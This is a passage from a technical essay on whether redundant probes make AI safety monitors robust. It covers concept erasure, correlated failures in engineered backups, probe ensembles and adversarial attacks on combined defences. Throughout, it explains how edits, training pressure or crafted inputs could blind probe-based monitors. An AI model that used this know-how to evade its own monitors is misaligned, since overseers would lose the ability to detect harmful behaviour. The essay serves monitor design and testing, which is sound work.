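Such an edit can do little other damage. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an early language model, accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. This is an analogy for safety monitoring, but it suggests a model could lose a whole set of synchronized copies without becoming noticeably less useful.

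The theorem does not rule out a useful alarm after an erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some linear scores can still have an informative AUROC when the class averages are equal. Suppose every harmless request scores 0, three quarters of harmful requests score −1, and the remaining quarter score 3. Both averages are 0, so an ordinary fitting procedure would return a constant. Yet an alarm for scores above 2 would catch a quarter of the harmful requests with no false positives. This cannot happen in the toy model, because its noise has the same shape for harmful and harmless requests. It might happen with real activations, so a developer should measure recall directly after an erasure instead of inferring it from the theorem.

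### Why repeated erasure is a poor way to count copies

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), removes a concept in rounds. A researcher fits a linear probe, deletes its direction from the activations, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats this until new probes do no better than chance. The refitting experiment by Shah and colleagues was in effect one round of INLP. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that the gender signal spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

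The number of rounds is probably not the number of copies. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applied the method at layer 20 of two chat models and found 22 directions for refusal in Llama3-8B-Instruct and 26 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also found 22 directions for emoji use and 22 for capitalization in the Llama model, and 27 and 35 respectively in the Qwen model. If each direction were a copy, both models would protect emoji use and capitalization at least as well as refusal, which seems unlikely.

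INLP often needs many rounds because it removes poorly chosen directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the gender signal from word embeddings with one projection along the difference between the class averages, where INLP needed 10 to 15. They explain that the classifier INLP commonly uses, a support vector machine, finds its direction mainly from examples near the boundary between the classes and largely ignores the many examples farther from it. Its direction can therefore miss $\delta$, and later rounds have to remove what remains.

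INLP can delete far more dimensions than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable. LEACE deleted only 17, because the averages of 18 word classes can differ along at most 17 dimensions.

Even a well-aimed probe can produce the wrong count. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a layer stores the pair $(S + N,\ N)$, where $S$ is the concept and $N$ is an unrelated quantity. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers $S$ exactly, so the best probe has weights $(1, -1)$. INLP deletes that direction and leaves $S + 2N$, which still contains a trace of $S$, so a second round also finds something. If the layer stored $(S, N)$ instead, one round would be enough,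 even though it would hold the same information in different coordinates. In a test by Jin and colleagues with a concept that needed two dimensions, changing the coordinates raised the count from two to eight, the total number of dimensions available.

*What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) found that INLP needed more rounds on BERT representations as the dataset grew. In the same experiments, accuracy on held-out examples eventually fell far below chance, so the procedure was leaving an artificial pattern behind as well as removing information.

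In the toy model, the number of INLP rounds instead understates the redundancy. The best probe already points along $\delta$, so INLP stops after one round, even though the monitor can lose any one of the four directions and keep most of its recall. Because the count can err in either direction, a better test is to remove the parts that a plausible fault or attack would remove and measure how much recall is left.

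### Copies for different inputs

The single edit works because all the copies respond to every harmful request. Suppose instead that half of the harmful requests concern weapons and half concern cyberattacks, and that each type shifts the activation by 4 units along its own direction, at right angles to the other. Harmless requests stay at zero, and the noise is 1 in each direction. A monitor with a probe for each type, both set to a 0.5% false-positive rate, catches 92% of harmful requests. The average harmful request lies halfway between the two types. Erasing the direction from zero to that average leaves the weapons requests on one side of the harmless ones and the cyberattack requests on the other. With their thresholds reset, the two probes would still catch 60% at the same total false-positive rate of about 1%. A single new probe fitted to all the data would fail because the harmful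 and harmless requests would have the same average.

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that after an erasure hides gender across a whole dataset, a classifier might still recover it among nurses alone. The same problem appeared in medical imaging when He and colleagues used LEACE to remove signs of a chest tube from three image models' representations of chest X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still tell who had a tube.

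They also proved that erasing a signal everywhere can involve a trade-off. Suppose harmfulness is associated with a request's topic, and an edit equalizes the harmful and harmless averages within each topic. Any remaining difference between the overall averages comes from harmful and harmless requests having different mixes of topics, and removing it requires making the topic unreadable to linear probes. An attacker who needs the model to keep track of the topic may have to leave that difference in place.

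These signals are still specialized, like the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, so a design that also had to keep working if one signal was lost would need several copies for each type of harm.

### Nonlinear copies

A model can also encode a concept without changing any averages. Suppose two features are each $+1$ or $-1$, and they match on harmful requests and differ on harmless ones. Within each class, both possible combinations are equally common. Each feature then averages zero in both classes, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess, but the product of the two features is always $+1$ for harmful requests and $-1$ for harmless ones.

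After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove the gender information that linear classifiers could read, a small neural network still identified the gender bias of words with 85% accuracy, so a nonlinear signal had survived. Nonlinear codes can also arise during training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports this in an image model whose linear signal the researchers kept erasing at one layer.

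This makes a nonlinear copy harder to remove, but not necessarily safe. After *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from biographies, the accuracy of three other families of nonlinear classifier was within 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points of that achieved by always guessing the more common gender. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can block every possible nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, since in the worst case a model could effectively encrypt the concept. That would be of little help to a developer, whose own probe would have to break the same encryption.

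### Copies recomputed at later layers

After a concept is erased at one layer, the next layer can compute it again. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) observed this in a model that estimates the distances to galaxies (*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*). The model represents how spread out each galaxy's light is, and a linear probe predicted this from the first block's output with an $R^2$ of 0.903, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

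No single part of that block was essential. The best of its 12 attention heads alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.767, but the other 11 together gave 0.771, and switching off the best head barely changed the distance estimates. This is the toy model's first kind of protection, in which the system keeps working after losing a part. LEACE then reduced the whole block's $R^2$ to 0, as the theorem requires, but after the next attention layer the $R^2$ was back to 0.909, almost the same as in the unedited model.

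The recovered signal did not fully replace the original. The researchers also fitted a linear probe for redshift, the measure of distance, to the model's final representation. The erasure lowered this probe's $R^2$ by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for an erasure based on shuffled labels. Recovery may also have been fairly easy, because the researchers fitted the eraser to an average over all the tokens for each galaxy, and the pattern across individual tokens could have survived for the next layer to use. A harmfulness signal at the final token of a prompt might recover in a similar way if earlier tokens still carried the evidence. The researchers did not test this, and their model processes galaxies, not text.

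Someone who can edit the model at every layer could defeat this kind of backup too. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer after another, fitting each new eraser to activations that the earlier ones had already changed. The order matters because erasers fitted separately to the unedited model can miss what later layers recompute. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose sharply, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. But language models use grammar to predict nearly every word, so removing a narrow safety signal at every layer might do much less damage, especially if only the monitor used it.

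### Stable rank

Researchers who want a single number for how widely a signal is spread often use the stable rank. They put one activation change in each row of a matrix $M$, such as each harmful prompt's difference from the average harmless prompt, and calculate

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. The result is 1 if every change lies along one line, and $m$ if the changes are equally strong along $m$ perpendicular directions. Ordinary rank counts every direction with any variation at all, so a trace of noise can raise it to the maximum. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses stable rank for this reason, since small noise has much less effect on it.

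Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest one, so it doesn't show how the rest are distributed. Suppose the largest squared singular value is 100. One further direction with a value of 50 gives a stable rank of 1.5, and so do fifty further directions with a value of 1 each. There might be a usable backup in the first case, but probably not in the second. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) therefore reports stable rank alongside a version of effective rank that accounts for the whole distribution.

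A more serious problem for monitoring is that stable rank is lowest for copies that can replace one another and higher for specialized signals that can't. If all four copies in the toy model respond equally to every harmful request, the rows of the matrix are identical apart from noise, and the underlying signal has a stable rank of 1. If four equally strong signals each respond to a different quarter of the requests, the stable rank is 4. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured values of about 1 to 3 for refusal in a small open model, but we can't determine from these values alone whether its refusals have any backup.

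## What does fault-tolerant engineering say about backups that fail together?

Engineers have relied on backups since the 1950s and have learned a lot about why they fail together. Most of their evidence comes from electronics, aircraft and conventional software, so it applies to monitors only by analogy. But the arithmetic applies to any system with backups, and it shows how quickly redundancy loses its advantage when failures coincide.

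### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, considered how to build a dependable computer from components that sometimes misfire. In his simplest design, three identical machines receive the same input, and the system accepts whatever answer at least two of them give. If each machine errs independently with probability $\eta$, and the component that takes the vote errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the output is wrong with probability

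$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

With a perfect voting component, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. With an imperfect one, repeated voting controls errors only if the component's own error rate is below one in six. If that rate is 8%, the error rate of the output settles at about 10%. If it is above one in six, errors accumulate until the output is no better than chance.

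The system still can't be more reliable than its last component. Von Neumann got around this by replacing each wire with a bundle, which he read as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carried a pulse and "no" if at most 7% did. With components that err 0.5% of the time, the chance of a malfunction falls from about 3% with 1,000 wires per bundle to a few in ten billion with 10,000.

These figures hold only if the errors within a bundle are independent. Wires that branch from one source all carry the same mistake, so von Neumann's circuits shuffle the wires between stages. Without the shuffling, each wire in a memory circuit would feed back only into itself, and the bundle would be separate memories, each as error-prone as a single-wire memory. Von Neumann assumed in his calculations that malfunctions were independent, but he described dependence between them as "a good deal more realistic".

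A system can act on any single monitor's alarm instead of taking a vote. Suppose three monitors err independently, each missing 30% of bad cases and flagging 1% of harmless ones. A rule that requires two alarms misses 21.6% of bad cases and flags 0.03% of harmless ones. A rule that acts on any single alarm misses only 2.7% of bad cases, the chance that all three monitors fail at once, but flags almost 3% of harmless ones. The single-alarm rule gains more recall from redundancy, but it also loses more recall if the misses coincide.

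### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Physical parts wear out at different times, but a programming mistake is there from the start. N-version programming tries to protect against such mistakes by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions on each input, and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested its assumption that separate teams make unrelated mistakes in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

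Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and checked each version's 241 outputs per case against a trusted reference program. A version failed a case if it crashed or got any output wrong.

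Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed at once. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced roughly 130 joint failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

A shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain why versions failed together. A version from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a version from California also failed on all 323. The failures usually came from subtle points of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in theory but goes wrong at limited numerical precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the middle one as the vertex.

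The count probably overstates the harm to a voting system, because two versions could fail on the same case by getting different outputs wrong. It also comes from one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not say that the method never works. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence that multiple versions bring some improvement over one, but no agreement on how much.

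### Some inputs are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written separately could fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that would fail on input $x$. The chance that one randomly chosen version fails is the average of $\theta$ over the inputs the system receives. The chance that two fail together is the average of $\theta^2$, which is

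$$E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is what the result would be if the versions failed independently. The variance can't be negative, so on average two versions drawn from the same pool never do better than that, and they match it only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the versions will on average fail together more often than independent failures would, even if the programmers never copy or meet one another.

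The same applies to monitors. Suppose that a fifth of bad cases are hard to recognise, and that each monitor independently misses 90% of those and 15% of the rest. Each monitor then misses 30% of bad cases overall. With three monitors, all three miss 14.9% of bad cases, more than five times the 2.7% expected if their misses were independent overall, and nearly all of those are hard cases. Majority voting would miss 97% of the hard cases, compared with 90% for a single monitor.

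Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from one pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if developers deliberately use different methods, so that different inputs are hard for different versions. If methods A and B have difficulty functions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the chance of a joint failure is

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

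and the covariance can be negative. Say that monitor A misses 10% of deception in reports and 50% of deception in conversation, while B does the opposite, and the two kinds are equally common. Each misses 30% overall. Two monitors of type A would both miss 13% of cases, but A and B together miss only 5%, which is better than the 9% expected from independence. This is strong support for building monitors in different ways, although specialists like these are still poor spares for each other.

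Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide effort between methods for some systems that need only one working version. A rule that acts on any single alarm creates this kind of system. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule except under conditions that nobody could check in practice.

### What a shared cause costs

Safety analysts in the nuclear industry have used a simpler model, the beta-factor model, since the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from an event that disables every component at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of $n$ monitors misses a share $q$ of bad cases, then all of them miss about

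$$q_n = \beta q + \left((1-\beta)q\right)^n$$

Take $q = 30\%$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The shared cause accounts for 6% of bad cases. Each monitor misses another 24% for its own reasons, and three monitors all do so on $0.24^3$, or 1.4%, of cases. The total is 7.4%. A fourth monitor reduces only the second part and brings the total to 6.3%. (The formula ignores a small overlap between the two parts. Including it gives 7.6% and 6.4%.)

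| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause | All miss, with easy and hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.8% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.0% | 7.0% |

Adding monitors never brings the figure in the third column below 6%, but halving $\beta$ to 0.1 would bring it down to 5.0% with three monitors. A developer with three monitors should therefore usually try to make them less alike before adding a fourth.

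*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects some well-known cases from aviation and spaceflight in which different kinds of shared cause made backups fail together. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance computers, and on its first flight in 1996 both shut down almost simultaneously because the same software produced a number too large for either to handle. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989, shrapnel from an exploding engine on a DC-10 cut all three hydraulic systems, even though they had separate pumps and differently designed power sources.

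It is also hard to prove that $\beta$ is small. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft need. The same problem affects monitors at much lower levels of reliability. Four independent monitors that each miss 10% of bad cases would all miss the same case once in 10,000. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 30,000 bad cases with no joint miss. The AgentDecept experiment had 37 bad runs for its false-claims probe.

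### Malicious faults

So far, this section has treated failures as accidents. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how many backups a system needs if a faulty component can do anything, including giving different information to different parts of the system. They imagined a group of generals, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. All the loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's plan.

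Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant says the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant receives the same messages whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, so he can't tell who the traitor is. In general, agreement despite $m$ traitors requires at least $3m + 1$ generals. If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, a traitor can no longer misreport an order, and agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

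The result without signatures assumes that every message arrives unaltered and that the receiver can identify its sender and detect when a message is missing. Copies of a signal inside one network don't meet these conditions. They all write to the same residual stream, where a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote. The stream adds the components' contributions together without recording which component made each one. A probe can't distinguish a missing warning from a harmless request, because its score is low in both cases.

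A monitor can avoid part of the problem by reading each copy directly and deciding outside the model. The copies then don't have to agree with one another, and $2m + 1$ copies are enough to outvote $m$ corrupted ones. But this still requires a limit on how many copies an attacker or a training process can corrupt. For separate computers, the limit might come from separate locations, operators and passwords. Copies in one set of weights have no such barriers between them, so choosing a value of $m$ would be guesswork.

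### When extra safeguards reduce safety

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that backups can even make a system more dangerous. Sagan was writing about proposals to add guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. Long extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describe three ways this can happen.

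First, a backup can cause all the units to fail together. An extra aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine also had a 1% chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of losing all power would be 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three, so the plane would be less safe with three engines than with one. Adding guards can do similar harm, since each new recruit might be working for the attackers.

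People also make less effort when they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. He notes that engineers rarely consider it because mechanical parts are unaware of each other. Copies in a network are unaware of each other too, but training could have a similar effect. If a developer trains several copies together to produce one correct alarm, then once the first copy detects a case, little error remains to train the others to detect it. Training each copy to produce the correct alarm on its own would avoid this.

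The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joint had two rubber O-rings to seal in hot gas. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would make the first ring slow to seal. Managers dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings. An AI company might similarly give a model more access because it has several copies of a warning signal, even though all the copies depend on the same training.

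Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends on an assumed number. In Sagan's model, each added guard subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, which starts at 75%, so a force of six is useless. If each added guard instead multiplies individual effectiveness by 0.85, the force's overall effectiveness never collapses, and with a multiplier of 0.95 the force becomes almost perfectly effective. Larger forces can also require two people for every critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. Bunn proposed measuring performance in mock attacks instead of arguing from first principles.

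Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms and found that only the common failure, on its own, made security decline. Shirking led to wasted effort and made the common failure worse, while overcompensation reduced the system's margin. The simulation's curves are also assumptions, so it mainly shows which mechanism deserves the most attention. The most reasonable position seems to be that of Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), who argue in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that backups rarely fail independently, but adding one usually still makes the whole system less likely to fail.

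### Language models make similar mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes a revival of N-version programming now that language models write programs cheaply. However, versions written by one model, or by several similar models, may share the same misconceptions. Researchers have measured how similar different models' mistakes are. Their results are closer to AI monitoring than evidence from aircraft engines is, but they concern answers and grades, not probes on activations.

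*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Buying a monitor from a different company is therefore a weaker form of forced diversity than it might seem. However, the 60% figure can't be used as a value of $\beta$, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. A monitor can miss a case in only one way, so $\beta$ has to be estimated from how often two monitors miss the same case.

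Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very good models will agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$, from the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

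For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.42. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, which gives more detail than their final choices.)

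Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. In a separate experiment, strong models learned more from a weaker supervisor when the two knew different things. This suggests that an overseer closely related to the model it checks will tend to approve the errors they share. The studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither tested deliberate deception, so the size of the effect for today's monitors is unknown.

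### Copies that share weights, data and gradients

Eckhardt and Lee's argument needs the least adjustment to apply to copies inside one network. It assumes only that some bad cases are harder than others, and copies trained on the same data will probably find the same cases hard. A developer can check for this by comparing the share of bad cases that every copy misses with the product of their individual miss rates, at a fixed false-positive rate. Training all the copies against one set of difficult examples could make their misses overlap more. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

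Von Neumann's result applies poorly to probes. His components failed at random, so one that erred the first time could be right when the calculation was repeated. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a program's fault, by contrast, reappears whenever the same circumstances recur. A probe likewise always returns the same score for the same activations, so running it again or storing five copies of its weights adds nothing. Whether several probes fitted in different ways do better has to be tested by measuring their detection rates.

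Gradients have no close parallel in conventional engineering. Shrapnel can cut three hydraulic lines, but only by chance. If training penalises a model for setting off alarms, each update adjusts every copy that contributes to the alarm, and $\beta$ for that event may be close to 1. It might be 0.2 for an unusual writing style and could be near zero for an edit that removes a single direction. A single redundancy figure for a model would therefore mean little unless it specified the event. Littlewood and Miller's remedy would be to make the copies differ in whatever the event acts on. For instance, each copy could be tied to its own secret key, with a test of whether suppressing one also suppresses the rest.

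Downer also warns that the equipment that manages the backups can itself be a single point of failure, and that a backup can fail unnoticed while it is idle. In a monitoring system, the code that collects the probes' scores and raises the alarm would be a single point of failure. As an example of an unnoticed failure, American regulators criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control in 1995 because its second slide, which the system rarely used, could break without anyone knowing, leaving the aircraft one fault away from disaster. A copy that only the monitor reads could weaken while the model's behaviour and the combined alarm both looked normal, so a developer would need to test each copy alone after every round of training.

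## Do several probes on the same model beat one?

On a fixed set of test cases, a combination of probes usually catches more than a single probe. This doesn't make the probes redundant, because they can back one another up only if they fail independently, and the gain can have other causes. Part of it may be lower variance. Each probe has flaws that come from its random starting point or training examples, and combining several probes cancels some of them. A combination may also use more information, because it reads layers or tokens that a single probe ignores. Experiments on language models have measured how combining probes affects detection rates, and a longer line of research on image classifiers offers an analogy.

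### Four ways to combine probes

The simplest method is to average the scores. If $k$ linear probes read the same activation $x$, their average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(w_i^\top x + b_i\right) = \bar{w}^\top x + \bar{b}$$

which is just another linear probe, with averaged weights. A single probe could have had those weights from the start, so averaging linear probes at one layer can only reduce variance. One edit that removes the direction $\bar{w}$ still blinds the monitor, however many probes went into the average.

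A developer can instead join the activations from several layers into one vector and fit a single probe to it. This probe can use evidence that no single layer contains. Suppose layer 20 carries a deception signal mixed with interference, and layer 10 carries only the interference. A probe on layer 10 alone can't detect the deception, but a joint probe can use layer 10 to subtract the interference from layer 20 and recover a clean signal. The joint probe depends on both layers, so a change to either can spoil it.

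A cascade uses detectors in sequence. A probe that needs little compute scores all the traffic and passes uncertain or suspicious cases to a larger model, which makes the final decision.

The remaining method is to raise the alarm if any probe fires, and its price is more false alarms. If eight independent probes each flag 1% of harmless cases, together they flag $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. To bring the total back to 1%, the developer has to hold each probe to a rate of

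$$1 - 0.99^{1/8} \approx 0.13\%$$

If the scores follow bell curves, this moves each threshold from 2.33 to 3.02 standard deviations above the harmless average. A probe that caught 75% of bad cases at the old threshold catches 49% at the new one.

Whether eight probes are worth this drawback depends on how their signals are related. The table below uses invented numbers to show each rule's recall at a total false-positive rate of 1%. In the weak-evidence column, every bad case raises all eight scores by 1.5 standard deviations, with independent noise. In the specialists column, each bad case raises only one of the eight scores, by 4 standard deviations.

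| Rule | Weak evidence on every probe | Specialists | Eight identical probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Average of eight | 97% | 18% | 20% |
| Any of eight fires | 41% | 84% | 20% |

Averaging works best when all the probes pick up weak evidence of the same thing, but it dilutes a strong signal from one specialized probe. Under either rule, eight identical probes detect no more than one would, but they add no false alarms because they all fire together.

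Real probes fall somewhere in between, so a developer should measure the combined false-positive rate on harmless traffic instead of calculating it. The worst case is when the probes raise false alarms independently but miss the same harmful cases, because eight probes then raise more false alarms than one and catch few cases that one would miss. This is quite plausible, since a false alarm may come from a quirk of one probe's training data, whereas all the probes will miss a case that the model itself doesn't represent as harmful.

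### The history of combined defences for images

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining defences would better protect a classifier from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make it mislabel them. Many defences stopped some of these images, and to fool a combination, an image would have to get past several at once. All three combinations they tested failed against an attacker who knew about them.

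One combination used three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and it rejected an image if any of them fired. Fooling the unprotected classifier took a change of size 0.11, measured as the distance between the original and altered images when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took a change of 0.18, which was 60% larger but still imperceptible. He et al. found that images made to fool one detector often fooled the others. Two of the detectors were trained classifiers, and the third checked for unusual activations in the last hidden layer. Images that fooled either of the first two also fooled the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added very little.

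Such overlaps occur because different networks have many of the same weak points. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that two digit-reading networks shared a 25-dimensional space of changes that fooled them both, so an attacker had many directions to choose from. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that two models' boundaries between classes are on average closer to each other than to the images, so a change large enough to cross one boundary is likely to cross the other. But the 2017 paper also presents a dataset on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so transfer isn't inevitable.

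Researchers then tried to train ensemble members to differ from one another. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes several methods, including one that trains members to disagree about the wrong answers and one that makes each member sensitive to changes in the image perpendicular to those that affect the others. But diversity can conflict with the robustness of each member. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that making each model less sensitive to small changes made it more robust on its own but also made the models more alike, so more attacks transferred between them.

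Ensemble members that process their inputs differently seem to do better than members that differ only in their weights. *ATHENA* (2020) combined many weak classifiers, each trained on images transformed differently. *AdROD* (2026) gave each object detector in a system for self-driving cars its own transformation of the input. This lowered the attack success rate by an average of 26.3 percentage points compared with varying only the weights, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. *CEAR* (2026) combines diversity training with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no input change below a certain size will alter the answer.

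The closest parallel to probing several layers of a language model is *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). They noticed that when altering a photograph of a dog made a network classify it as a car, the network's intermediate layers still mostly represented a dog. They put a linear classifier on each of several layers and combined the results. Because one badly misled layer would dominate an average or a maximum, they rescaled the scores and used one of the highest for each class, but not the very highest. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, they reported about 72% and 48% accuracy under attack, close to the best defences of the time.

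Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the system from its official code and got 62% and 48% on the original test. When they designed a test for this defence, accuracy fell to 11% and 14%. The layers had made different mistakes only when the attack targeted the network's final answer. The same could happen to probes on different layers of a language model, so a test with attacks aimed at some other monitor is weak evidence of how well they would hold up.

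The latest work in this line measures how concentrated the weaknesses of a group of models are. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count the fewest distinct inputs that together break a chosen share $1-\delta$ of $M$ models, and divide by $M$:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\left\{|V| : V \text{ breaks at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\right\}$$

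On handwritten digits, breaking a group of models took more inputs when their architectures and training were more varied. In another experiment, the researchers trained 20 varied models further on labels from a single teacher model. The number of inputs needed to break 85% of them fell substantially, but each model was about as hard to break as before, so testing the models one at a time would have missed the change. Probes on one language model resemble the students of a single teacher because they all learn from the same network's activations. For a monitor that raises the alarm if any probe fires, the worst value is $1/M$ at full coverage, because a single input then gets past every probe.

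These results are probably too pessimistic for a chatbot that people reach only through a company's servers. Attackers in the image studies usually had full access to the model, and an attacker can adjust pixels much more finely than words.

### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues fitted probes to a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 short prompts and conversations, and tested them on kinds of input that were partly or wholly missing from the training data. Their best designs contain something like an ensemble. An attention probe has several heads, each of which learns which tokens to concentrate on and takes a weighted average of its scores for them. The probe then adds up the heads' results. In a long document, however, the average can still bury a short harmful passage. The researchers' MultiMax design therefore uses only the highest-scoring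 token for each head:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h^\top y_j$$

where $y_j$ is the activation for token $j$ after a small neural network has processed it, and $v_h$ holds the weights of head $h$. A variant that they chose for further tests calculates attention averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

| Detector | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Misses, known jailbreaks | Misses, newly disguised attacks |
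|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The windows almost solved the problem of long prompts, even without long training examples. They gave the probe more information by letting it use evidence that averaging had obscured. Doubling the number of heads from ten to twenty did not help. The overall error, which gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, rose from 2.64% to 2.74%.

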